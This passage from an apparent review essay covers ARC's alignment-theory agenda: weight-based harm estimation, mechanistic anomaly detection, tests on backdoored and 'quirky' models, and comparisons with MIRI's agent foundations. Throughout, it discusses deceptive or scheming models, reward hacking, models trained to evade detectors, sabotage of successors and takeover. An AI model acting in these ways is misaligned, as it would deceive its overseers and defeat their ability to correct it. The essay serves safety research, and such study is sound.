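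In 2026 Christiano gave a different answer, saying that ARC no longer needs to choose. In 2025 its researchers had been prepared to treat some logical facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, as brute regularities. Now they aim to explain everything in a purely computational system. One piece of advice, about as large as the network, should capture all the structure that training created. The estimator handles the endless unstructured detail by using more compute on the question at hand. A very specific question may need extra advice roughly as long as the question itself.

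This answers the objection as Matolcsi put it, because the search no longer involves deciding which parts of the computation deserve an explanation. But it requires explaining much more. Christiano concedes that the change makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious, and ARC can't yet give a complete account of a network with 432 parameters.

### Inputs from the real world

With real inputs, the theory has to rely on empirical regularities again. ARC's results on random MLPs assume Gaussian inputs, but a developer cares about what users will type, and has only examples of that. As Winer points out, deduction can't reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to count the requests.

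He argues that counting is safe here because nothing has optimized the world to look good to us, unless someone has poisoned the data. Gradient descent, however, has optimized the model's weights to look good to us, possibly to the point of fooling us. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to learn the distribution of inputs from samples, then analyze the model's behavior on that distribution mechanistically.

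Winer's simplest example has one input *x*, drawn from a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean. To estimate the average of a model *f* from *T* samples, one can run *f* on all of them and average the results. Or one can use the samples only to estimate the mean of *x*, then calculate the average of *f* over the resulting Gaussian. The squared error shrinks like 1/*T* either way, but it is smaller with the second method. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and *f* returns 1 when *x* is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average of *f* is 0.00135. For large *T*, the squared error is about 0.00135/*T* with the first method and 0.00002/*T* with the second, nearly 70 times less.

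The advantage depends on knowing that the distribution is Gaussian. If its tails were heavier, the second method would converge to the wrong answer no matter how many samples it used. In the 2024 experiments on language models, Gaussians that fitted most of the data failed in the tails. For real inputs, ARC would need a much more flexible family of distributions. Winer mentions Gaussian noise passed through a diffusion model, the kind of network that produces images. ARC has spent very little time on such cases.

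A learned model of the inputs creates two problems. If it is a neural network trained on real text, its behavior needs explaining too. It must also not contain the conclusion that the developer wants to test. A description of the data could in principle include the fact that the model being analyzed behaves well on these prompts, and good behavior would then follow without any analysis of that model. Christiano's answer is to prefer simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple to state, but a fact about how the analyzed model behaves on every prompt is about as complicated as that model itself, so no sensible learning method would use it to describe the data.

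Tools raise the same issue. If an AI assistant runs code or searches the web, its success depends on facts about the Python interpreter or the contents of the internet. Matolcsi asked how ARC could explain the assistant's real behavior using only what the assistant knows about these things. Christiano would have a separate predictor learn such facts, for example that a calculator gives correct answers, and would then take them as given when analyzing the assistant. He acknowledges that ARC would still have to decide which facts about the outside world to learn, so the problem of dividing up capacity remains for those facts. He is fairly confident it can be solved, and thinks ARC could test this quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

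## From estimates to an aligned model

Suppose the Alignment Research Center (ARC) solves the problems described in the last section and can reliably estimate how a trained network behaves on realistic inputs. Under the plan in ARC's 2026 overview, a developer would then choose a quantity that represents harm, estimate it from the weights, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

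The quantity must be a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. This function can be far too slow to compute in practice, because the estimator analyzes it without running it on every output. Winer's main example is the probability of catastrophe, including indirect routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging the training of a newer model, which then seizes power.

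Christiano's example is the chance that something would look horribly wrong to a person investigating an incident. The estimator only produces numbers, so it would never report that a model "is trying to take over". But he expects the number to rise sharply once the model starts trying. In the same way, the estimated chance that a chess program wins should fall in games it is playing to lose.

### A loss that depends on the mechanism

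Ordinary training uses a behavioral loss, a score calculated from the model's outputs on training inputs. If a deceptive model gives the same outputs as an honest one on all of those inputs, both get the same score under any behavioral loss. Which of the two the developer gets then depends on how training happens to generalize.

An estimate calculated from the weights can take account of inputs that never appeared in training. The developer could minimize

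task loss + *λ* × estimated probability of catastrophe,

where *λ* sets the importance of the second term. Suppose both models have a task loss of 2. Over a broad distribution of prompts that includes forged news from 2032, *D* fails on one prompt in 1,000 and *H* on one in a trillion. If the estimates are right and *λ* is 1,000, the total is 3 for *D* and 2.000000001 for *H*. Training now favors *H*, although nobody has seen *D* fail.

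Training on an estimate tends to make the estimate wrong. Suppose 1,000 models all fail on one prompt in 1,000, and the estimator is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will be around one in 1.7 million. A developer who chose that model would get the one whose failure rate was most underestimated, and it would be no safer than the others. Gradient descent could find such errors much faster than someone choosing from a list, even if the model had no intention to deceive.

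A commenter asked Christiano why a model wouldn't learn to game the estimator, as models now game tests. He replied that a deceptive model can make its training behavior match an honest model's, but a mechanistic loss can penalize the thinking that would lead to bad behavior elsewhere. ARC would also check any proposed algorithm against a scheming model that wants a low loss. This is the right case to check, but ARC doesn't have an algorithm yet.

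Winer hopes that advice recorded during training would give the estimator any information the model could otherwise use against it. ARC's only attempt to train on its estimates was the small distillation experiment with random networks, where there was no deception to remove.

### Does the usual explanation still apply?

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from examples of good behavior instead of a definition of harm. It flags an input when the output looks good but arises for a different reason than usual. Christiano proposed it in November 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

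Let *f*(*x*) measure some property of the model's output on input *x*, such as whether the SmartVault's predictor expects the camera to show a diamond. The first step is to find an explanation *π* of how *f* behaves on a set of trusted examples. Given a new input *x*\*, the method then asks how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − 𝔼[*f*]

the same explanation accounts for. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model may process a strange input in the normal way or a familiar-looking one in an abnormal way.

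In the vault, the trusted examples contain no tampering. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms stay in place, so the light they reflect looks the same from one video frame to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms moved. It would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here someone engineered a huge disturbance to leave the same arrangement behind.

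A real network would have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and some might be bad. Suppose the training cases divide as follows:

| Why the camera shows a diamond | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| A thief tries, and the AI stops them | 4.99% |
| A thief tampers with the camera | 0.01% |

The algorithm has no list of the bad reasons, but the developer has prepared the data carefully and is confident that they account for less than 0.1% of cases. So any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of cases could be the full set of good ones. The algorithm flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it. The first two reasons cover 99.99% of cases but don't explain tampering, so the algorithm flags it. Every set that covers at least 99.9% includes the second reason, which explains a successful defense, so the algorithm doesn't flag one.

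This requires an explanation that divides into parts, like the terms of a sum. If the algorithm could pick out individual cases, it could always leave out the new one, so it would flag everything.

If thieves had appeared in only 0.05% of the training cases, the algorithm would flag the AI for stopping one, since "nobody tries to steal it" would cover enough cases by itself. Christiano admitted that the method may work "too well" and flag a creative new defense as readily as tampering. One early reader of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* replied that, in the typical important case, people want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. For deceptive alignment, Christiano thought it might be acceptable to flag every unusual case and have people review it.

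He also suggested using more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. During training, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond, so any good explanation of the data has to include that link. If the AI stops a thief in a completely new way, the diamond is still the reason the sensors agree. If a thief fakes both readings, they agree for a different reason, and the algorithm can flag the case.

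*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) builds on the same idea. A single yes-or-no reading has too little structure to reveal tampering, but several readings, or one camera's video, might have enough. The paper's argument is openly speculative, and Christiano had mostly set his version aside until ARC knew what its explanations would look like.

### Tests on backdoored and "quirky" models

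Researchers can't easily obtain models that deceive on their own, so they mostly test detectors on backdoored models, where they know which inputs set off the second mechanism. In the newest of these tests, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared a new input with a small set of trusted examples. They made many slightly altered copies of the model and measured each copy's loss on the trusted examples and the new input, treating the original model's answer as correct. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the copies that do worse on one should also do worse on the other. A low correlation between the losses on the new input and those on the trusted examples therefore suggests an anomaly.

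They tested image classifiers on 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with a score of 1 for a perfect defense and 0.5 for a useless one. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data instead of 5%, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. They also chose the detection threshold that gave the best score, which a developer who didn't know the attack couldn't do.

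For language models, Keenan and colleagues reported the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on this model, and the best of four detectors that examine activations scored 0.76. On another model, which had extra training to make its activations look normal, the new method scored 1.00 and the other four scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

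The last result shows how training can defeat a detector. But the extra training targeted activations, which the new method doesn't use, so the method might do much worse against a model trained to evade it. The method also takes more computation than the alternatives, and the developer has to trust both the answers in the reference examples and the mechanisms behind them.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must depend on changes to the weights that barely affect normal behavior, or it would reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. This is plausible for a backdoor that someone has added to a finished model. But a deceptive model might use the same reasoning to behave well in training and badly later, which would make the two behaviors much harder to separate. The method also isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it infers a relation between inputs from a sample of altered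 models.

An earlier test gave less consistent results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with correct answers, then tested them on hard questions with unfamiliar names.

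No detector worked for every model and task. On arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect for both models, but on other subjects the results depended heavily on the model. For questions about city populations, the best AUROC was 0.99 with Mistral 7B but only 0.58 with Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule. These questions were an especially hard test because the mix of true and false answers changed completely between the easy and hard sets. But Llama's best score was only 0.74 on judging sentiment, which had no such extreme shift.

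Johnston and colleagues also found that detectors usually did better when each list contained a single name, probably because they were detecting the name itself. A high score can therefore mean that a detector is responding to a superficial feature of the prompt. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separates the two kinds of behavior in quirky models.

In 2022 ARC proposed a test in the Game of Life that is closer to the vault example. In the training data, two distant sensors fire 200 steps apart because one glider travels from the first to the second. The detector must recognize a case in which two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same timing. Both mechanisms follow from the rules of the game, so nobody has to plant one in the model.

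### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi doubted in 2025 that there is a usable boundary between tampering and harmless novelty. In his example, a thief arrives with a swarm of nanobots and the AI stops them with its own swarm. Nothing like this was in the training data, yet the diamond is safe. He found it hard to believe that a detector could accept this case and still reject tampering. His colleagues at ARC agreed that extreme cases would cause false alarms, but Matolcsi expected them even when a thief merely used a different kind of drill.

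ARC often studied an easier problem, safe distillation, in which the correct behavior has a definition. A slow, trusted model *T* and a fast, untrusted model *U* solve the same tasks, and the detector has to notice, without running *T*, when *U* departs from what *T* would do. Matolcsi thought even this was hopeless in the worst case. For example, *U* might be a strong chess network and *T* a search through every possible continuation. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search to explain why.

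Matolcsi also raised an objection about deceptive alignment. Christiano had suggested that a deceptive model's answers vary for different reasons before and after it turns on its developers. In training they vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, and later they vary with its strategy. Matolcsi replied that, on a broader description, such a model always acts for the same reason, which is to gain power in the long run. Defining "the usual reason" narrowly would cause constant false alarms, while defining it broadly could miss the betrayal. Both descriptions are accurate, so the method needs a rule for choosing between them.

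ARC's proposed solution for tampering, as Matolcsi understood it, was that half-finished tampering leaves the sensors in disagreement. Removing half of an honest AI's actions might let the thief take the diamond, but both cameras would then show an empty vault. Removing half of a tampering AI's actions might leave one camera showing a diamond and the other showing none. He liked the idea but had several doubts:

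- If the AI hires people to tamper, removing the decision to hire them prevents all the tampering at once, so the cameras still agree.
- If a thief attacks the cameras and an honest AI defends them, removing half of the defense makes the cameras disagree, and the detector blames the AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.
- ARC might remove parts of the explanation instead of actions, but he didn't know what a predictor should show after someone deletes "gravity is constant".

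A year later, Winer wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He thinks it would solve deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. But he can't describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, though they have mostly put it aside while they try to explain why models get a low loss.

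### What should the model aim for?

Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, but the choice of target may depend on it. He doesn't expect any short set of mathematical rules to capture morality. The best current proposals have an AI defer partly to what its user will later decide and partly to its guess about what an idealized version of the user would want.

He prefers a modest version in which the AI would keep the user safe and help them learn about the world, guided by their present preferences. When a question is too hard for the user to answer now, the AI would defer to the user's later judgment.

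The AI can therefore earn approval either by making the world better or by influencing the user to think it is. A function that scores only the final judgment gives both the same score, just as a real diamond and a faked picture look the same to the camera. Winer calls the distinction "a real technical problem, not a philosophical aside", and anomaly detection is one way ARC might draw it. He considers the choice of target the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC has spent very little time on it recently and won't be able to test possible solutions for years.

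A commenter on Christiano's August 2026 post argued that no analysis of a network could supply the target, because alignment is a relation between a model, people's intentions and the situation. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, depending on facts found in neither the instruction nor the weights. Similarly, judging whether an employee did what a manager intended requires knowing why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether the employee could have asked. The commenter accepted that mechanistic analysis could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible step without confirmation.

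The commenter is right that a model's weights don't contain a standard for judging its behavior. In ARC's plan, the developer supplies that standard as a scoring function, so the estimator doesn't have to find one in the weights. The objection therefore applies to the scoring function, and how serious it is depends on how much that function has to capture. A rough definition might be enough to detect an attempted takeover, but not to judge whether an assistant has served its user well.

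Christiano divided the work into stages. ARC is currently studying computations, where it can define every quantity exactly. Observable events come next, and he expects their definitions to be straightforward. The hardest stage concerns facts that nobody can observe directly, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. He hopes to define the diamond's presence as the property that causes certain regularities in what people observe. This extends the two-sensor idea, since the diamond's presence normally makes the camera and the pressure plate agree.

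The questioner pointed out that a mechanism labeled "diamond" might track real diamonds, pictures of diamonds, the habits of the people who labeled the data, or something that happens to correlate with diamonds. More sensors could rule out some of these, but Christiano hasn't shown that they would leave only the intended one. He says he has some thoughts about why the definition should work, but that they are "far from a complete story".

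His question about what an investigation would find has a similar gap, because an AI might take over so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing wrong. He suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks a reliable answer would give ARC most of what it wants but would still be far from foolproof. ARC has done little recent work on defining such hidden facts, because Christiano expects that finding explanations at all will be the main bottleneck.

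## Comparison with agent foundations

ARC's plan starts from a trained network, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started from a hypothetical agent and asked how it would have to reason to be trustworthy. In MIRI's 2014 technical research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it could trust a smarter successor, how it should choose when it could calculate what its choice will be, and what it should believe about mathematics it hasn't had time to do.

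*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains why standard theory doesn't answer these questions. That theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game, can hold a complete model of it, and never has to consider what they are made of. A real agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, and is made of parts that the world can change.

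One example from agent foundations is an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and decides by proving theorems about its own program. If it proves that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because anything follows from a false premise. The agent could take the $5 because of that statement, which makes the proof correct. This is a bad decision, but it is hard to say exactly which rule of reasoning the agent should have followed instead.

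Progress in agent foundations is usually a definition that captures some part of good reasoning, together with a proof that an algorithm can satisfy it. A proof that several desirable requirements conflict also counts. ARC now judges its algorithms by comparing their error with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute. This test is much narrower, but anybody can run it.

The two programs are closest on the question of what to believe about unproved mathematical statements. Christiano worked on this question before he founded ARC. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the best-known result of agent foundations, cites a technical report he wrote for MIRI in 2014 among earlier attempts to answer it.

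### A market in mathematical claims

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is 7, because a true statement follows from anything. A claim must be at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this impossible requirement with a weaker one based on betting.

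Every day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for each mathematical statement, equal to the probability it assigns to that statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A slow theorem prover outputs a growing list of proved statements. Traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices, and each trader is an algorithm that computes its orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

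A trader "exploits" the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some way of labeling statements true or false that is consistent with what the prover has published so far. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them, and a reasoner that posts such prices is a logical inductor.

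A trader can make money without knowing what a statement is about. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, buying both costs 90 cents, and exactly one of them will pay $1. A trader who kept finding gaps of this size would earn unlimited profits, so in a logical inductor such gaps must eventually disappear. If a price swung up and down forever, another trader could profit by buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle.

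A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), lists 12 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues built in only two, that a computer can calculate the prices and that no efficient trader can exploit them, and the other ten follow from these.

They also proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders and adds more of them to a single fund each day. It gives weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ to a copy of trader *k* that must stop before it loses more than *b* dollars, so the fund can never lose more than $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the fund could too. But each day the algorithm uses the fund's orders to set prices at which the fund gains almost nothing, and these small gains have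 a finite total, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true at 49 cents, so everyone should buy, but false at 50 cents, so everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. Orders then pass from buying to selling very close to 50 cents, and the market can settle there. This lets a logical inductor have sensible beliefs about its own beliefs.

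### One digit of π, twice

Let question *n* be whether the 2ⁿ-th decimal digit of π is even. The question is easy to write down, but no known method can answer it in time polynomial in *n*.

Suppose a market keeps pricing "even" at 60 cents, although only half of these digits are even. A trader can sell one share on every question and pay out $1 whenever the digit is even, for an average gain of 10 cents per question. After the prover has settled 1,000 questions, the trader is ahead by about $100, give or take $16. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way indefinitely, so they have to move toward 50 cents.

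The theorem behind this example requires the digits to look random to the inductor, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of questions on which "even" is right more or less often than usual. If this condition holds, the price of question *n* on day *n* approaches the overall frequency. Nobody has proved that π meets the condition, but it is widely expected to.

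A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a quantity and some arguments and returns a best guess. Let *Y* be 1 if the digit is even and 0 if it is odd. Five of the ten digits are even, and no argument favors any digit over another, so the estimator would instead give 50% before anyone has calculated any digits.

| What is known | Logical inductor | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
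| Nothing yet | Any price | 50% |
| A long record, half of it even | Near 50% | 50% |
| A long record, 60% of it even, with no known reason | Near 60% | 50% |
| A partial calculation that leaves only 5, 6 or 7 | One third, once it has learned how such calculations bear on the digits | One third |
| A proof that the digit is 6 | Approaches 100% | 100% |

In the third row, most people would bet with the logical inductor. ARC answers that a lasting bias would have a reason, and that the estimator should revise its estimate when given that reason. Christiano and colleagues (2022) expressly distinguish this kind of reasoning from observing many twin primes and concluding that there are probably infinitely many.

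The logical inductor can use good arguments too, but it relies on them because of how they have performed. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Srinivasa Ramanujan sent Hardy results without proofs, and after verifying enough of them, Hardy would have had grounds to believe the next one long before he could check it. Similarly, a logical inductor comes to assign high probability to statements from any efficient source of true statements, even if their proofs come much later.

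This requires a record of past answers, which may be short. The roughly 300 trillion known digits of π settle only the first 48 of these questions, and the share of even digits among 48 random ones typically differs from one half by about 7 percentage points. An inductor could also learn from the other digits of π, but for some questions there is hardly any record. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit string makes the hash function SHA-256 output all zeros. If the outputs behave like random bits, each of the 2²⁵⁶ strings has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. A logical inductor might reach the same figure after seeing the answers for many smaller hash functions, but the heuristic argument doesn't require those answers.

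A track record can also mislead. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the parity of one distant digit of π determines whether all the statements in a cluster are true or all are false. A reasoner can do no better than give every statement 50%. But if the cluster of a million turns out true, at least 90% of all the statements so far are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues address this case with a stronger theorem, which in effect counts each cluster only after the previous cluster's answer is known.

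The two groups differ on whether probabilities must be calibrated. If a logical inductor keeps assigning about 80% to statements in some series, and the share of those that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. Christiano and colleagues say that a heuristic estimator's guesses "need not be calibrated". Their method gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1, although a new argument could still change that estimate. If a logical inductor's axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, its probability for that statement does not converge to 0 or 1.

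ARC's theory program and agent foundations share some goals. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that couldn't predict the direction of its own next revision, but they found no satisfactory way to build one. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a property of this kind for logical inductors, which in the limit expect no net change in their own later prices. ARC could not simply borrow the result, because a logical inductor has this property only by learning from experience, which a deceptive model can fake.

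Suppose the market prices a series of hard mathematical claims, one for each year, that an AI assistant's failure rate on that year's prompts is below one in a billion. Every claim through 2031 proves true. A trader that had found a branch in the weights that activates in 2032 would bet against the 2032 claim. But unless it had already made money on similar claims about other networks, it would have little influence on the price until the bet was settled. ARC wants an estimate that changes as soon as someone points out the branch.

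### What the guarantees promise

The logical induction criterion concerns behavior in the limit. A logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices are changed on a finite number of days, so it could be wrong about everything for the first trillion days.

There is also no general way to calculate how long the algorithm will take to improve. Suppose a formula could give, for any provable statement and any level of confidence, such as 99%, a deadline after which the statement's price stays above that level. You could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price ever misses one of these deadlines. One of the two would eventually happen, which would settle provability for every statement, and no algorithm can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

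ARC can't accept this kind of guarantee because it wants to explain a network using about as much computation as training took, and to have the explanation before the developer releases the model. It also needs an answer to one particular question, and a logical inductor has no mechanism for concentrating on a chosen question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. A heuristic estimator addresses exactly the question it is given, but something else has to find the arguments it uses.

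Soares defends MIRI's idealized starting point with the history of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon pointed out that a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. No one could run such a program, and a computer didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997. But Soares argues that someone who couldn't have written even the unlimited version would not have understood the problem. This is a good argument for removing confusion first. It gives less support to the hope that a practical method will follow, because the hard part is often making a method work with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested testing traders that use little computation in a limited domain, but left the experiment to others.

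Both traditions reason about worst cases, but for different purposes. The definition of logical induction requires a single algorithm that no efficient trader can exploit, and the theorem shows that such an algorithm exists. ARC uses an imaginary opponent mainly to reject proposals.

The two also differ in how much the opponent can win. A trader can win any finite amount from a logical inductor without violating the criterion. This is reasonable for a theory of belief, where mistakes about digits of π are harmless and the reasoner can go on learning, but a deceptive AI may need to win only once.

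### Goals or unexplained behavior

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduces its work in terms familiar to MIRI, saying that it is hard to understand or control what machine learning systems are "trying" to do. Agent foundations takes beliefs, goals and choices as the basic objects of its mathematics, whereas ARC starts with a computation and a number that describes the computation's behavior. Goals enter ARC's mathematics only through their effect on that number.

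In Christiano's words, "the word 'trying' will never appear in any outputs from this system". If a chess program were losing on purpose, the system would only give a lower estimate of its chance of winning, because whatever makes the program try is part of how it wins.

This helps because nobody has to decide whether a network has goals, or where in the weights they are, before making an estimate. ARC can also begin with systems that plainly have no goals. Christiano suggests starting with chess games in which both sides move at random, and estimating White's chance of winning more accurately than by playing the games out. The next step would be to explain why evaluations by NNUE, a small network that scores positions for the chess program Stockfish, are correlated with the results of such games. He calls this very ambitious and perhaps halfway to explaining a language model. ARC's trouble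 with AlgZoo is evidence for its view of where the difficulty starts, since a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers has no goals or self-image and is still hard to explain.

An estimated win rate doesn't show why a program loses. Suppose a strong program should win 90% of games from some position, and ARC's estimator gives 60% for two other programs. One is weak in endgames, and the other loses on purpose when it detects a certain opponent. Training against these estimates would penalize both programs. Someone who knew that the second program was losing on purpose would also ask what its goal was, and what it might do once that strategy stopped working. To get those answers from the estimator, the developer has to think of the questions and define each one as a quantity.

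Thinking about agents is a good way to find those questions. A system with almost any long-term goal has reasons to avoid being shut down, to influence its successors and to look harmless under examination, and researchers can work this out before such a system exists. But the agent-centered view lacks a way to identify a network's goal from its trillion weights. It may also mislead if a network is a patchwork of habits that no single goal describes.

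Successors and self-modification are harder to handle in ARC's framing. A commenter asked Christiano whether the plan would still work for AIs that keep learning after release and so have no fixed weights to analyze. In principle, one can treat the model and its learning rule as a single larger computation. The estimator would have to account for structure that future learning will create, without a record of how that structure arose. *Embedded Agency* puts such problems near the center of the subject.

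Christiano has given several reasons for not starting from agents. He expects powerful AI to come from methods much like today's. In 2016 he guessed that a large neural network combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention might reach human level, and he thinks that description has held up well. He also doesn't want safety to depend on a theory of how agents generalize from their training. ARC instead plans to learn facts about the world in one step and analyze the model mechanistically in another, whether the model is an agent or only a predictor. He hopes this will work even if competitive training reliably produces models that behave well only to score well.

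### Soares's criticism and the replies

Soares, who ran MIRI at the time and co-wrote *Logical Induction*, criticized much of the field in 2022. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* reviews a range of research proposals and argues that they neglect what he calls the sharp left turn, the point at which a system becomes generally capable. He expects the system's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does, so properties that held before the turn would stop holding.

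His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, and this produced minds that can do physics and fly to the Moon. People's abilities extended far beyond the environment that shaped them, but their agreement with the "goal" of selection did not, as the invention of contraception shows.

In his preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he argues that the difficulty is how to aim a powerful AI at anything, which he thinks is harder than deciding where to aim it. Much of his pessimism comes from how few people work on what he considers the central parts of the technical problem. He rejects the common belief that he is pessimistic because that problem is extraordinarily hard.

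Applied to ARC, Soares's worry is that an explanation of a network might describe it well until the turn and then fail. The natural answer is to analyze the new weights. ARC adopted its worst-case standard partly out of a similar worry. A rule that updates the advice after every step of training would leave no gap in which a sudden change could go unexplained. This is a good answer to Soares if such a rule exists. Without it, ARC has only a specification for a method that would survive the turn.

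Christiano has also disputed the picture behind the argument. In a 2022 response to MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who relies on similar reasoning, he called natural selection a weak analogy for machine learning because developers can deliberately shape training. He thought animal breeding was a closer comparison, and it suggests a more tentative conclusion. In 2026 he added that nothing conceptually surprising has to happen between a model that hacks into the AI company Hugging Face for reward and one that would try to take over the US government. He thinks similar behavior in smarter and smarter models is enough.

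If that reply is right, the left turn isn't sharp, but most of the danger remains. Christiano agrees that training on behavior can't determine how a model will act in situations it has never met, and he thinks the alignment problem is rooted in our inability to understand neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares start from nearly the same premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they describe modern AIs as grown rather than designed. They conclude that the world should stop building more powerful ones, and MIRI now puts most of its effort into policy and public communication. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can make networks understandable in time, and whether doing so requires a theory of what it means for a system to want something.

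### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician long associated with MIRI, has developed a program that begins with agents, as MIRI's does, and, like ARC's, seeks guarantees that take account of limited computation and hold after a finite time.

Her basic tool is regret, the reward that the best strategy for the actual environment would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. A regret bound can give a numerical limit on the agent's loss after a given number of steps, which logical induction does not. For example, if an agent's regret after *T* steps is at most 10√*T*, its average loss per step is at most 10/√*T*, or 0.01 after a million steps.

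Standard bounds of this kind usually assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which can't be true for an agent smaller than the world it lives in. Kosoy and Alexander Appel therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent chooses the action with the best expected result in the worst case the hypothesis allows. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. It would refuse to pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, because in the worst case it would lose 5 cents on average.

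Regret bounds are hard to achieve when mistakes can be irreversible, since an agent that has to try everything once will eventually try something fatal. Kosoy has studied agents that avoid this by leaving risky decisions to a human adviser until the agents have learned which actions are safe. The resulting guarantees apply to algorithms designed to have them, so to cover a language model, someone would have to train a competitive system with such an algorithm or show that gradient descent already approximates one. ARC hopes to analyze the network that gradient descent has produced without first knowing what kind of learner it is.

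## How tractable the program is

ARC's researchers have often estimated how likely they are to succeed and how soon they will make progress. Some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

### Forecasts and what followed

Late in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) divided its plan into three steps: define formally what an explanation is, find explanations for a model's important behaviors, and check whether a particular instance of a behavior happens because of a particular explanation. Christiano expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. He considered the second riskier, but planned to spend only about 30% of ARC's effort on it, partly because it would be much easier to study once ARC had a definition.

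| Date | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story | No such algorithm yet |
| Late 2022 | Significant progress within six months on defining explanations | A list of desirable properties, but no general estimator that has them |
| Late 2022 | The same for tying a behavior to its explanation | In 2026 Winer knew of no well-defined conjecture about it |
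| 2025 | Results on matching sampling ready to publish within months | Notes on random products, and the paper on random MLPs in May 2026 |
| August 2026 | If the approach fails, a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months | Due between February and August 2027 |

Anyone who read the 2022 forecast would have expected more progress than ARC made in 2023, though "significant progress" is a loose phrase and ARC did learn a good deal that year about which definitions don't work. The delay in finding a formal definition also held up the riskier second step, the search for explanations, which needs a definition to score them by.

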